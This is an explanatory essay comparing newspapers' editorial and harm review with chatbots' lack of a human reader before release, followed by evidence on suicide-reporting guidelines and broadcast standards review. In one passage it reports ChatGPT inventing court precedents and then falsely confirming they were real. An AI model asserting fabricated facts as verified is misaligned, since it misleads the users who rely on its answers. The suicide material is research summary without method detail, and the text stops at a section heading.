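# The missing editor in generative AI: what publishing's harm review offers chatbots

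## What did editors check before publication, and what do chatbots lack?

In editorial review, someone other than the writer reads a text before release and has the power to change or stop it. Reviewers look for mistakes, for unfairness or legal danger to the people in a story, and sometimes for harm to the audience. Newspapers built whole departments to do this. Broadcasters have standards and practices departments, which check scripts, programmes and advertisements against written rules before they air. Health organisations have written guidelines on reporting suicide that editors can apply.

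AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT now write a great deal of what the public reads. They generate each answer on request, and no person reads it before the user does. Since at least 2024, journalists and technologists have argued that the companies behind these chatbots do a publisher's work and should take on some of a publisher's duties. To judge that argument, readers need some idea of what editors did with an ordinary newspaper story.

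### From the reporter to the front page

Suppose a New York Times reporter in early 2017 has just finished a story about a surgeon who botched several operations. *A Hard Look at Times Editing in the Digital Era* describes how the story would be edited. It was written by Liz Spayd, then the paper's public editor (an in-house critic who took up readers' complaints). The story goes first to an assigning editor, known at the paper as a "backfielder". This editor does the heaviest work, which includes finding holes, reviewing sources, questioning facts and perhaps rewriting. Backfielders also have to know when to alert the legal department, according to a Columbia Journalism Review article on the paper's editing cuts.

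A copy editor reads the story next, and is useful largely because they did not assign it or spend weeks with it. The copy editor checks spelling, grammar, clarity and house style, queries anything that looks wrong, and writes the headline. One newspaper's guidelines, reprinted in Poynter's *Copy Editing Protocols* (2018), encourage copy editors to be sceptical and describe them as standing in for the reader. The head of the copy desk, known as the slot, then reads the story quickly. A routine story may stop there, but one that could ruin a surgeon's career would probably go on to the head of the section and perhaps to the paper's top editors. According to Spayd, three editors read most stories other than breaking news, and six or more might read a front-page story.

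Standards editors work outside the main chain of editors and advise colleagues on fairness, sourcing, language and framing, according to The New York Times' job advertisement *Assistant Standards Editor* (2025). The equivalent desk at The Washington Post also enforces the corrections policy and advises on the most complicated stories, according to the Post's job advertisement *Standards Editor*. In January 2020 the Times announced that it would roughly triple its standards desk, partly so that the desk could review many more stories before publication, as iMediaEthics reported in *New York Times is expanding Standards Dept., editor will advise opinion section*.

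The other specialist is the libel lawyer. David McCraw, who vetted stories for the Times, explained the work in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Think like a libel lawyer* (2019). A publisher risks a lawsuit when it prints a false factual statement that damages someone's reputation, so McCraw reads a story from the point of view of the person it portrays worst. In the surgeon's case, he looks for an innocent explanation that the surgeon's lawyers could build from the same facts. Most Times stories need little or no such review. An attorney also has to assume that the reporter has the facts right, because checking them all would cost far too much, according to the Lenfest Institute's *Elements of Nonprofit News Management*.

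The lawyer advises the editors, who make the decisions, and some decisions require senior editors. Under The Washington Post's policies, as they appeared online in early 2020, the executive editor, the managing editor and the department head had to deliberate before the paper used information from a single unnamed source. The paper could not publish a source's information if the source would not let the reporter identify them to any editor. Under The New York Times' *Ethical Journalism*, department heads and ranking editors interpret the ethics rules. They may delegate that job, but they "remain responsible for decisions made in their name."

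If an error about the surgeon got into print anyway, the Post was committed to telling readers promptly what was wrong and what was correct. It did not name the reporter or editor at fault, and its policy was not to remove published articles.

### Six separable functions

Take away the job titles and six things remain that the chain did for the story:

1. A second reader. Someone other than the writer reads the text.
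2. A check before release. The reading happens while the text can still change.
3. A written standard. Stylebooks, sourcing rules and ethics guidelines set out what the reviewer should look for.
4. Power to stop. Somebody can hold the text back, whatever the writer wants.
5. A named person who answers for the text. The reporter signs it, and particular editors stay responsible for their decisions about it.
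6. Correction afterwards. When an error gets through, the publisher tells its readers.

A publication can have some of these without the others. A small paper with no lawyer and no standards desk can still keep a stylebook and run corrections. Doctors advise patients without anyone reviewing what they say first, but they can be held liable for bad advice under malpractice law.

Most of the evidence for how well the full set of checks worked is testimony from people who worked inside it. Spayd describes a feature meant to show the mood of the country through 11 portraits, ten of them of men until a copy editor noticed. Vento, in *As copy desks vanish, ‘the stakes are higher’ for newsrooms*, interviewed a former Chicago Tribune copy editor who once garbled a headline that only one other person looked at before it ran. Merrill Perlman, who used to direct the copy desks at the Times, told Vento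 that without copy editors, everyone who touches a story has a vested interest in it. A 2015 study by the journalism researcher Fred Vultee, which Poynter (2017) summarised, found that readers think better of well-edited news and will pay more for it. This finding concerns readers' opinions and doesn't measure how many errors editors caught or how much harm they prevented.

Editorial review also failed at times. In June 2020 the Times blamed a "rushed editorial process" for an opinion piece by Senator Tom Cotton that fell below its standards, as reported in TheWrap's *NY Times Says Tom Cotton ‘Send in the Troops’ Op-Ed*. Years earlier, the paper had printed stories in which its reporter Jayson Blair invented events and sources. Editors mostly check a story for gaps, tone and consistency and otherwise trust the reporter, so a fluent fabrication like Blair's can get past all of them. Columbia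 Journalism Review also found the Times uneven in its corrections, careful about misspelt names but sometimes slow over errors that outsiders considered glaring.

Some people inside the Times thought much of the editing was wasted. An internal report complained of "low-value line-editing", and one journalist complained that no editor could leave a story alone. Editing was also expensive. In early 2017, by Spayd's count, the newsroom had more editors than reporters, photographers and other journalists in the field. The Times eliminated its separate copy desk later that year, and The Texas Tribune laid off its entire copy desk in 2023. Cuts elsewhere had started long before, and Poynter (2016) reported that newspapers already had half as many copy editors as they once did.

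The cuts have continued. In September 2026 the newspaper chain McClatchy laid off more than ninety unionised workers at seventeen publications, according to union figures in Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* (2026). *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that one of the chain's papers, the Idaho Statesman, lost three of its four editors. Many other newsrooms never had the full set of checks. Few can pay a lawyer to vet stories, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *How to vet your own stories to reduce legal risk*, and Poynter (2019) acknowledged that a standards editor might be a luxury for the largest organisations. There are exceptions, such as the investigative newsroom ProPublica, whose copy editors read everything it publishes. But anyone who says chatbots fail to meet the standard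 set by "the editor" is comparing them with a well-funded newsroom at its best.

### How a chatbot writes an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of a word. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, gives the example of "Mary had a little": most people will predict "lamb", and so will the model. To write an answer, the system takes the user's message, the conversation so far and any instructions from the developer, and breaks them into word pieces. The model calculates a probability for every possible next piece. The system picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the text. It repeats these steps with the longer text until the model produces a marker for the end of the answer.

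Without further training, the model would only continue text in the style of its training data. Developers therefore add post-training, which makes the kinds of answer they want more likely, including refusals of some requests. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists pre-training, post-training, and evaluation that continues after release.

An editor can check very little of a chatbot's writing before the user sees it. No text exists until the user asks, and the same question can produce different wording the next time, so nobody can approve the answers in advance. The answer also depends on what the user said earlier, and a sentence that is harmless in one conversation can be harmful in another. Many chatbots also display the words as the model produces them, so the user may read the first paragraph before the last one is written. OpenAI warns in *Streaming API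 responses*, a guide for software developers, that this makes moderation harder because a partial answer may be more difficult to evaluate than a finished one.

### Which functions survive

Of the parts of editorial review, written standards have the closest equivalent in chatbots. Developers write rules for how their models should behave and train the models on them, somewhat as a newsroom gives its reporters a stylebook.

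Chatbots retain, in part, the second reader, the check before release and the power to stop publication, but programs do this work instead of editors. One is a classifier, which sorts text into categories such as "self-harm" or "not self-harm". In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI recommends moderation and human oversight to outside developers who build products on its models, and it will return moderation scores along with the text. According to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *New feature*, the scores help a developer decide whether to show the answer. Each developer can therefore choose whether those products have a second reader. The model can also decline to answer, but it is the writer in this comparison, so its refusal is not a check by a second reader.

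A model's check of its own work is a weak substitute for a second reader. In Technology and Society's *What AI Owners Can Learn From Journalism* (2025), the journalist Marybeth Sandell recounts an early incident in which a lawyer filed a court brief full of precedents that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether the precedents were real, and it said they were. The judge looked for them and found none. Models have improved much since then, but the incident still shows why newsrooms wanted a reader who had no part in the writing.

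No named person signs a chatbot's answer. OpenAI tells users on its help page *What is ChatGPT?* that they own the output and have the right to sell it. Ownership is different from responsibility, and a company may still be liable for what its chatbot writes, but no individual at the company has decided that the particular answer was fit to send.

Mistakes are harder to correct in a chatbot's answers than in a broadcast. OpenAI asks users to press a thumbs-down button when an answer goes wrong, and these reports can help improve a later model, but they don't help other people who received the same mistake in slightly different words. The New York radio station WNYC corrects a significant factual error in the next newscast when it can, or on a later day at a similar time, so that roughly the same audience can hear the correction. A chatbot has no such shared audience, so the developer would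 have to find each person who received the wrong answer.

Developers have mainly moved the review from the text to the model that writes it. They train and test the model before releasing it. A newspaper that worked this way would vet a reporter thoroughly before hiring, then print almost everything the reporter wrote without reading it, using software to check for certain subjects.

The technology itself does not cause these gaps. At Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer, an Ohio newsroom, a specialist uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn reporters' notes into articles. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), the specialist and the reporter both verify the result, paying attention to quotations, which the software is most likely to get wrong. The editor in charge told the magazine that errors come up but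 that none has reached publication, though this is the account of someone running the experiment. A note under these articles, quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *An Ohio Newspaper Has A New Star Writer. It Isn't Human*, tells readers that staff have reviewed them. The newsroom uses the same kind of model as chatbots do, but with all six functions in place. It can do this because it publishes a limited number of stories and can wait for a person to read each one.

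### Who says that an editor is missing

Early versions of the argument were mostly about trust in news. In *OpenAI should be copying journalists’ principles, not just their content*, Baird (2024), an executive at BBC Studios, urged technology companies to borrow five principles from BBC News: fairness, transparency, respect, clarity and courage. Baird applied them to training data, privacy and company leadership, but did not ask for anyone to read the output. At the end of that year, *AI companies grapple with what it means to be creators of news* addressed editing more directly. In it, Harrison Dupré argued that a search engine that writes even a short summary, rather than curating other people's work as a list of links, makes editorial choices and takes on the responsibilities that come with them. In January 2025, Sandell's essay proposed a code of conduct, and ombudsmen to handle complaints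 about erroneous or harmful content.

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) start from an old distinction between carriers and publishers. A phone company is not responsible for what its customers say, but a newspaper is responsible for what it prints because it chooses the words. Schneier and Sanders argue that Google exercises the same kind of editorial discretion when its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, rewrite material from many websites. They conclude that a company that would be liable for a human writer's summary should also be liable for a machine's. They were responding to a German court ruling that held Google responsible for such summaries. Pacific Sun's *A Summary Judgement of Chatbots, Search Engine Overviews and Other BS* describes the ruling as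 preliminary.

Schneier and Sanders calculate that an error rate of about 10 per cent, across more than five trillion searches a year, produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true figure is lower, but even a small fraction of it would be far more than any copy desk could check. They therefore propose liability, which makes someone answerable for the text and leaves the company to work out how to prevent the errors.

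News publishers have a stake in this debate. A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of The New York Times, has accused AI companies of failing in a core responsibility to give the public trustworthy news (*New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news publishers should fight AI platforms*), and the Times has sued OpenAI over its use of the paper's articles. The criticism may still be right. A more serious limitation is that nearly everyone in this group writes about accuracy, attribution and reputation. Newspaper editors and libel lawyers mostly checked for these, which protected the truth and the people in the story. A person in distress who asks a chatbot for advice needs protection as a reader, and ordinary newsroom checks offered much less of that. The Post's policies did require a warning on potentially offensive material and forbade links to sites that abet illegal activity,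 but such rules were a small part of the whole.

### Was there ever a check to lose?

Much human communication has always had little or no review. Book publishers generally leave accuracy to the author, who often has to hire a fact-checker if they want one. Even ordinary editing is under strain. Kreizman argues in *It’s Getting Harder to Spot AI in Contemporary Publishing* that book editors need more time and space to edit. Live radio broadcasts words almost as soon as they are spoken, and nobody vets a private letter or a phone call. On social media, any check comes after people post, when someone complains or the platform's moderators step in.

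"The editor is missing" can mean two things. One is that a kind of text that used to be checked now reaches readers unchecked. This happens when a newspaper cuts its editors and prints machine-written copy that no one has time to read. It also happens, at least in part, when someone reads an AI summary instead of the edited article it summarizes. The other meaning is only that chatbot answers have no editor. For much of what people ask, chatbots aren't replacing anything that was edited. Someone who types a worry into a chatbot late at night might otherwise have phoned a friend or posted on a forum, where no editor would have checked the reply. None of these writers tries to measure how often chatbots replace edited text and how often they replace conversation.

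If there was never a check, the case for having one can't be that it restores something readers used to have. The best argument is that a chatbot's answer combines features that used to come separately. It is as private and responsive as a letter, but a single company's model writes every answer, so a fault in that model can appear in many conversations at once. A friend's bad advice doesn't spread that widely, but a newspaper's mistakes can, which is one reason a second person read the story about the surgeon before it ran.

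## What do suicide-reporting guidelines ask, and do they save lives?

Unlike most newsroom checks, suicide-reporting guidelines are meant to protect the reader. They rest on the idea that some news stories about a suicide lead other people to take their own lives, and that reporters and editors can lower the risk by changing what they print and where. Researchers have tested both the idea and the guidelines many times, so the evidence is much better than for ordinary editing.

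The World Health Organization (WHO) issued its first international guidelines for reporting on suicide in 2000 and has revised them three times, working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention from 2008. Many countries have their own versions, most of them voluntary. The current WHO edition, *Preventing suicide* (2023), lists six things to do and eight to avoid. Its intended readers include editors and copy editors as well as reporters.

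### The 14 recommendations

WHO asks journalists to include three things. The first is accurate information about where to get help. In the United States, for instance, anyone can call or text 988 at any hour, and in the United Kingdom and Ireland people can call the charity Samaritans on 116 123. WHO prefers these details at the beginning of a story but also accepts them at the end, and it recommends naming only a few services because a long list can overwhelm people. The second is facts about suicide and its prevention, preferably without the myths, since readers of "myths versus facts" articles tend to remember the myths. The third is stories about people who coped with hard circumstances or suicidal thoughts, because a reader in similar trouble may adopt the same ways of coping.

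Six recommendations concern what to leave out:

- the method
- the place
- language that sensationalises or romanticises suicide, makes it seem normal or presents it as a solution
- explanations that reduce a death to a single cause
- photographs, recordings and social media links
- the details of a suicide note

WHO is most concerned about descriptions of the method, because they can show a vulnerable person what to do. If editors decide they must mention the method, they should do so once, in general terms, in the middle of the story. The other details can make it easier for readers to see themselves in the person who died. For example, a report that blames a death on a break-up may affect readers who are going through one. It is also inaccurate, because suicide always has several causes. WHO also prefers "died by suicide" to "committed suicide", which implies a crime.

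Three more recommendations deal with how much coverage a suicide gets and how prominent it is, because the risk grows with both. Editors should not make a suicide the top story or repeat it unduly, should keep sensational language out of headlines, and should take particular care when a celebrity has died. WHO suggests putting the story on an inside page of a newspaper, or after the second or third break in a television bulletin. These decisions often belong to someone other than the reporter. Because a careless headline can undo the care taken in the article, WHO suggests that the reporter and the headline writer work on the headline together.

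The remaining two recommendations protect people who help to make the story. They ask journalists to be cautious about interviewing bereaved relatives and people who have been suicidal, and news organisations to recognise that the work can affect their staff.

WHO accepts that some suicides are newsworthy and doesn't ask journalists to avoid the subject. Its list of common myths includes the belief that talking about suicide encourages it.

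### How a news story could lead to more suicides

In 1897 the sociologist Émile Durkheim accepted that some people are open to suggestion, but thought imitation too rare to change a country's suicide rate. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) describes how this view lost support after 1974, when the American sociologist David Phillips compared months in which a suicide had made the front page with months in which none had. Over the 20 years he studied, 33 months had a front-page suicide, and suicides rose significantly in 26 of them. Phillips called this the Werther effect, after a 1774 novel by Goethe whose hero dies by suicide. By many accounts, readers across Europe imitated the hero.

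Later results have been less uniform. Domaradzki classified 98 original studies of newspapers, television and film, including drama. Of these, 69 found a harmful effect, 16 found none, nine had mixed results and four found a protective effect. This count gives small, weak studies the same weight as large, careful ones.

A better approach is to combine the numbers themselves, as Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues did in 2020 in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*. They reviewed 31 studies and excluded the 11 most open to bias from their main calculations. Fourteen of the rest compared the total number of suicides before and after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. On average the total rose by 13 per cent (95% confidence interval 8 to 18 per cent), usually over about four weeks. Eleven studies looked at suicides by the method the media had reported,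 and these rose by 30 per cent (18 to 44 per cent).

WHO concludes that these deaths are additional, rather than suicides that would have happened a little later anyway. If the deaths had only been brought forward, suicides should drop below normal after the rise, but WHO reports that no matching drop follows.

The 13 per cent figure is probably somewhat too high. The published results were lopsided in a way that could mean studies finding no effect had stayed unpublished. Three of the 14 studies also concerned the same death, the actor Robin Williams's in 2014, and with only one of the three included, the increase falls to 10 per cent. The figure also averages very different cases, with an increase of about 17 per cent after the deaths of entertainers and 8 per cent after those of other celebrities, some of them regional politicians most people would not have known.

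For suicide coverage in general, the same researchers found that each additional article was associated with a 0.2 per cent change in suicides across five studies, which is indistinguishable from zero. But these studies counted every article that mentioned suicide, so harmless and helpful articles may have masked the effect of harmful ones, and most studies followed deaths for only a few days. The evidence of harm is therefore strong for heavy coverage of a famous person's death but much weaker for a short report about someone unknown.

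A famous person's suicide does not always have a measurable effect on the number of suicides. Suicides rose by about 10 per cent in the United States, Canada and Australia in the months after Williams died. Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, repeated the analysis there and counted 2,051 suicides in five months, when 1,949 were expected. The 5 per cent difference could have been due to chance. Williams may have been less popular in Britain, the reporting more restrained, or help easier to find, but Pitman and colleagues had no direct evidence for any of these explanations.

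Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues suggest three ways in which coverage could cause suicides:

- Identification. Readers may identify with the person who died, either because they are alike in age, sex or circumstances or because they admire them. The larger increase after the deaths of entertainers fits this explanation.
- Normality. Repeated coverage can make suicide seem an acceptable way to deal with difficulties.
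- Availability. A report brings a method to mind more readily, so someone already thinking about suicide may be more likely to choose it. The 30 per cent increase in suicides by the reported method fits this.

The total number of suicides rises after coverage, so availability can't be the whole explanation. If coverage only affected which method people used, the total would stay the same. Death statistics can't otherwise separate the three mechanisms, and more than one may affect the same reader. WHO's list addresses all three. Leaving out the method reduces availability, careful language avoids making suicide seem normal, and leaving out photographs, notes and simple explanations gives readers less to identify with.

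### When stories of survival help

If people imitate what they read, stories about surviving a crisis might prevent suicides. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010) tested this in Austria in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*. They coded 497 press items about suicide and compared their content with later suicide rates. Suicides tended to rise after items that dwelt on suicidal acts and death. They tended to fall after items about people who had mastered a crisis, in areas where those items reached a large share of the population. The researchers called this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to take his own life when others remind him of the alternatives. The protective finding rested on roughly 45 items, about 9 per cent of those coded.

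Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Is the narrative the message?*, tried a similar comparison in Toronto with many more articles. They took 6,367 articles about suicide, published between 2011 and 2014, and divided them into three groups:

- 2,882 "Werther" articles, which reported either a celebrity's suicide or another person's suicide together with the method
- 355 "Papageno" articles, which contained something protective, such as a message of hope or details of local services, and described no suicide or attempt
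- 3,130 articles that fitted neither description

For each article, the researchers compared the number of suicides in the city in the week before publication with the number in each of the four weeks after. Suicides fell after Papageno articles, rose or levelled off after Werther articles, and hardly changed after the rest.

The sample is smaller than it looks. The analysis treated every article as a separate event, but four years contain only about 208 weeks, so on average about 30 articles were matched to each week's death count. The researchers also built their groups from codes made for an earlier project. An article could count as a Papageno story because it listed a helpline, even if it didn't describe anyone surviving a crisis.

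The most striking figures concern a song by the American rapper Logic, whose title was the telephone number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. According to WHO, the helpline received over 9,000 more calls than expected during the 34 days when the song had most attention on social media, an increase of 6.9 per cent. There were 245 fewer suicides than expected over the same days, a fall of 5.5 per cent. Nobody knows how many callers had heard the song. It also had a far larger audience than a newspaper feature would, so the figures are weak evidence of what one article can do.

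All three of these results come from comparing publicity with death statistics. WHO also cites eight randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assigned people to see either material about coping or something else. A pooled analysis of such trials found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. Random assignment provides better evidence that the coping material itself made the difference. But the trials measured suicidal thoughts, and most people who have them don't act on them.

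### What newspapers changed

Guidelines can help only if journalists follow them. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries that compared the periods before and after a set of guidelines came out. Fourteen of the studies looked at reporting. The results are risk ratios, which are the share of articles that followed a recommendation afterwards divided by the share that followed it before. A ratio of 1 means no change, and the ratio of 1.33 for leaving out the method means that the share grew by a third, for instance from 30 to 40 per cent.

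| Recommendation | Studies | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Say where to seek help | 8 | 3.48 (0.92–13.10) |
| Give facts about suicide and prevention | 13 | 1.56 (1.30–1.88) |
| Report stories of coping | 7 | 2.04 (0.83–5.03) |
| Take particular care with celebrity suicides | 5 | 1.79 (0.82–3.91) |
| Take care when interviewing bereaved people | 5 | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) |
| Avoid top placement and repetition | 6 | 0.98 (0.78–1.12) |
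| Leave out the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15–1.53) |
| Leave out the place | 7 | 1.12 (0.90–1.38) |
| Avoid sensational, romantic or normalising language | 11 | 1.12 (0.98–1.29) |
| Avoid single-cause explanations | 10 | 1.16 (1.02–1.33) |
| Avoid sensational headlines | 12 | 1.06 (0.99–1.13) |
| Leave out photographs, recordings and links | 11 | 0.99 (0.94–1.04) |
| Leave out details of suicide notes | 6 | 0.96 (0.93–1.00) |

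No study measured the fourteenth recommendation, on the wellbeing of journalists. Scotti Requena and colleagues found clear improvement on three of the others: giving facts, leaving out the method and avoiding single-cause explanations. The ratio for helpline details is the largest in the table, but countries differed so much that the true average could be anything from a slight decline to a thirteenfold increase. Placement, photographs and suicide notes showed no improvement. Editors may be more willing to drop a detail from the text than the things that draw readers to a story, though the studies did not test this.

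The reported drop in single-cause explanations of suicide is doubtful. Smaller studies tended to report larger improvements, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Two recent studies in the pool, from Canada and India, found that such explanations had become more common.

In Canada, *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2024) compared articles in major Toronto publications from before and after a campaign by suicide-prevention experts to work with the national press. The share of articles that mentioned the method fell from 53 to 18 per cent, and photographs of the person who had died almost disappeared. The share that named local sources of help rose from 1 to 28 per cent, and the share that described warning signs rose from 1 to 35 per cent. But the share that gave simplistic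 reasons for a suicide also rose, from 9 to 21 per cent.

Those are large changes for a voluntary code, but they hardly affected which stories newspapers chose to tell. An article can leave out the method, print a helpline number and still be about a death. Sinyor and colleagues also sorted all 3,065 articles from 2020 and 2021 with a major focus on suicide by their overall message. More than half were about someone's death or attempt, and fewer than 4 per cent were about someone's survival.

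Other journalists have also followed the guidelines' "don'ts" more closely than their "dos". Kenny, Goldfinger and Lewis, in *Examining adherence to suicide reporting guidelines in initial reports*, checked 100 early reports on celebrity suicides that major outlets published between 2004 and 2018. The reports followed the don'ts 83 per cent of the time and the dos 26 per cent. A brief, plain report will satisfy most of the don'ts automatically, but each of the dos takes extra words and some research.

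India's Press Council adopted WHO's guidelines in 2019. *Progress towards prevention of suicide in India by improving print media reporting* (Armstrong, Haregu and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,681 articles from 2016 with 512 from 2023, all from nine of the most widely read daily papers in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. The overall changes were small. The share of articles that mentioned the method fell from 93 to 87 per cent, and the share that gave a support service's contact details rose from 2.5 to 9 per cent. But the share that attributed suicide to a single cause also rose, from 53 to 71 per cent.

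Two English-language papers accounted for most of the improvement. At The Hindu, the share of articles mentioning the method fell from 86 to 14 per cent, although the second figure is only two articles out of 14, because the paper was also running fewer stories about suicide. At The New Indian Express, the share fell from 90 to 31 per cent, and the share giving a support service's contact details rose from zero to three-quarters. The five Tamil-language papers barely changed. Only 18 per cent of people in the state can read English, so most readers were getting much the same coverage as before.

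### Why some newsrooms complied

Guidelines supply a written standard, which is only one of the things a newspaper's chain of editors provided. Someone with authority in the newsroom still has to adopt the standard and make sure colleagues use it.

At The Hindu this seems to have begun before the Press Council acted. SNEHA, a local suicide-prevention charity, had long had ties to the paper, which had run free advertisements to recruit volunteers for its helpline. SNEHA invited the chairman of the newspaper company to an event that included sessions on media reporting of suicide, and the company decided to write its own policy. Journalists there were already thinking about changes when Armstrong and colleagues interviewed them in 2018. Elsewhere in the state, crime reporters wrote most of the suicide stories as short incident reports, working closely with the police, and journalists told the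 researchers that such stories attracted readers. The Press Council had circulated its guidelines in English.

In 2014 Canadian journalists published their own guidelines, called Mindset. Some of the advice matched WHO's, but the first edition denied that news stories lead to imitation and suggested that reporters cover suicides "the same way they cover murders." Reporting did not become less harmful in the following months. In 2015 suicide-prevention experts began holding forums with journalists and editors. Eventually a main author of Mindset helped write the psychiatrists' guidelines, and the psychiatrists' group contributed to a later edition of Mindset, which calls the evidence for contagion robust. The big improvements in Toronto's papers came after journalists and psychiatrists began giving the same advice.

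Australia has probably done the most to keep its guidelines in use. Media professionals helped write them, journalism schools teach them, and an ongoing project called Mindframe visits newsrooms, briefs staff and answers questions. Scotti Requena and colleagues note that Australian journalists got better at following recommendations that made little difference elsewhere, such as taking care with celebrity deaths.

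These cases suggest that guidelines work better when newsrooms are involved in them, but they don't prove it. Scotti Requena and colleagues planned to test whether more training and outreach led to better reporting, but they couldn't because many of the original studies did not record whether any had taken place.

### Did fewer people die?

The best-known success was in Vienna. Suicides on the city's subway rose steeply from 1984, and newspapers covered them dramatically. In mid-1987 a working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and negotiated an agreement with the press not to report such cases. Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess (1994) found in *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* that subway suicides fell by 75 per cent in the second half of that year and stayed low for five years. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck also counted attempts in *Preventing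 Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* and put the fall at more than 80 per cent. According to WHO, Vienna's overall suicide rate fell by 20 per cent, so it is unlikely that people simply turned to other methods.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, Austria acted when the numbers were unusually high, and such numbers often come down by themselves, though they seldom fall so abruptly and then stay down for years. Second, Viennese newspapers almost stopped covering these deaths, so the case is good evidence for reporting much less but weaker evidence for the present guidelines, under which newspapers still report suicides but do it differently.

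Researchers later compared suicide rates across Austria in the 17 years before the guidelines and the 18 years after, dividing the country by how widely people read the cooperating newspapers. The national suicide rate fell after 1987, and the effect was clearest where cooperation with the media was strongest. This helps to rule out some other causes. An economic recovery or a new treatment for depression might lower suicides across Austria, but there is no obvious reason why either would do so mainly where people read particular newspapers.

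Canada's results were less encouraging. In the Greater Toronto Area, suicides averaged 70 a month before the campaign took full effect and 62 a month afterwards. After Sinyor and colleagues adjusted for unemployment, prices and population, chance alone would produce a fall as large as the one that remained about one time in eight. The later period also partly overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers suspect that the campaign saved few lives because newspapers kept telling stories of death instead of survival. This explanation would fit the Papageno evidence, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

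Scotti Requena and colleagues found only three studies that measured deaths, the Austrian one and two from Canada. Their combined estimate is 3 per cent fewer suicides after the guidelines, with a confidence interval from 16 per cent fewer to 11 per cent more. The three results also varied so much that the average means little.

Journalists in several countries have resisted the guidelines because they consider the evidence too weak to justify changing how they report. The main problem is that all of these studies compare whole populations before and after some event, and other things change over the same years, such as the economy, health services and the way coroners record deaths. Researchers usually can't tell whether the people who died had seen the coverage. The rise in suicides in Canada and Australia after Robin Williams's death also casts some doubt on the guidelines, since journalists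 in both countries had been reporting suicide more responsibly.

No single study can answer this objection, but together the results would be hard to explain if coverage had no effect. Suicides by the reported method rise more than suicides in general. The increase usually peaks within three days of the news and levels off after about two weeks, which is much faster than economies or health services change. After one celebrity's death in Austria, suicides increased most in the regions where the country's largest newspaper sold best. Some researchers have found fewer suicides during newspaper strikes. The randomised trials also show that what people read or watch can change their suicidal thoughts.

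Nearly all of that evidence supports the claim that coverage can cause suicides. The case that guidelines prevent them is indirect. Certain kinds of story do harm, and guidelines make some features of those stories less common, so guidelines should save some lives. This argument is reasonable, but the number of lives saved could be small, particularly where newspapers still put these stories on the front page and print the photographs.

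More evidence from outsiders would also help. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler co-led the 2023 edition of WHO's guidelines, Jane Pirkis led the 2008 edition, and both co-wrote the 2020 and 2026 meta-analyses. Their expertise makes them well suited to this work, and they reported the weak result on deaths plainly. Still, the field depends heavily on a small group of people evaluating advice they helped write.

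Sinyor and colleagues cite an estimate that Australia's guidelines prevented more than 100 suicides in five years and were highly cost-effective, but that estimate depends on the same uncertain link between guidelines and deaths. Still, a newspaper loses very little by leaving out a method and adding a helpline number, so even a modest chance of preventing a death is reason enough to do both.

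## How do broadcasters review drama and advertising before it airs?

Broadcasters have reviewed suicide scenes in dramas for decades, often before anyone has filmed them. A newspaper can report a suicide without describing the method, but leaving it out may take more away from a drama, because the writers invented the death and chose how much of it the audience would see.

The evidence that fiction leads to imitation is weaker than the evidence that news does. Domaradzki found only 20 studies of fictional stories, compared with 78 of real deaths, and cites a review in which real deaths were about four times as likely to produce an imitation effect. Still, some results are hard to explain without imitation. Suicides, including those by the same method, rose after a German television series showed the suicide of a 19-year-old man, and rose again when the series was repeated years later. In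 Britain, hospitals saw 17 per cent more cases of the same kind of self-harm in the week after the hospital drama Casualty showed a character harming himself. A fifth of the patients who had watched the episode said it had influenced their decision.

### A network drama from outline to broadcast

An editor in a US network's standards and practices department, who works separately from the producers, may first read about a teenage character's suicide in a drama's plot outline, which is only a few pages long. At that stage, changing the story takes almost no work. The editor can ask what purpose the death serves and whether the story gives the character any alternative.

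The script comes next, usually in several drafts. The editor sends back notes on particular lines and scenes, such as a request to keep the camera outside the room. Producers seldom accept every note. They may argue that the scene needs what the editor wants to remove, offer a substitute, or give up one line to keep another.

The editor can't tell from a script exactly how a scene will look, so they also watch a rough cut, an early edit of the filmed programme. A death that takes one line on the page can last three minutes on screen, and music can make it seem beautiful. The editor may ask for a shorter shot or a different take.

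If the two sides still disagree, the network decides, because it controls what it broadcasts. In 2009 Fox declined to air a finished episode of the cartoon Family Guy about abortion, and the episode later came out on DVD. The department can also act alone. In February 1960 NBC's censors cut a joke about a water closet from The Tonight Show, and the host, Jack Paar, walked off the next night's programme in protest.

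American broadcasters wrote their shared Television Code, which lasted from 1952 to 1983, partly to keep the government from setting up an advisory board. The code restricted detailed depictions of criminal techniques, as well as profanity and irreverence towards God. A standards department can therefore have plenty of work and power while mostly protecting the network from complaints rather than protecting viewers from harm.

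### Two tests for showing a method

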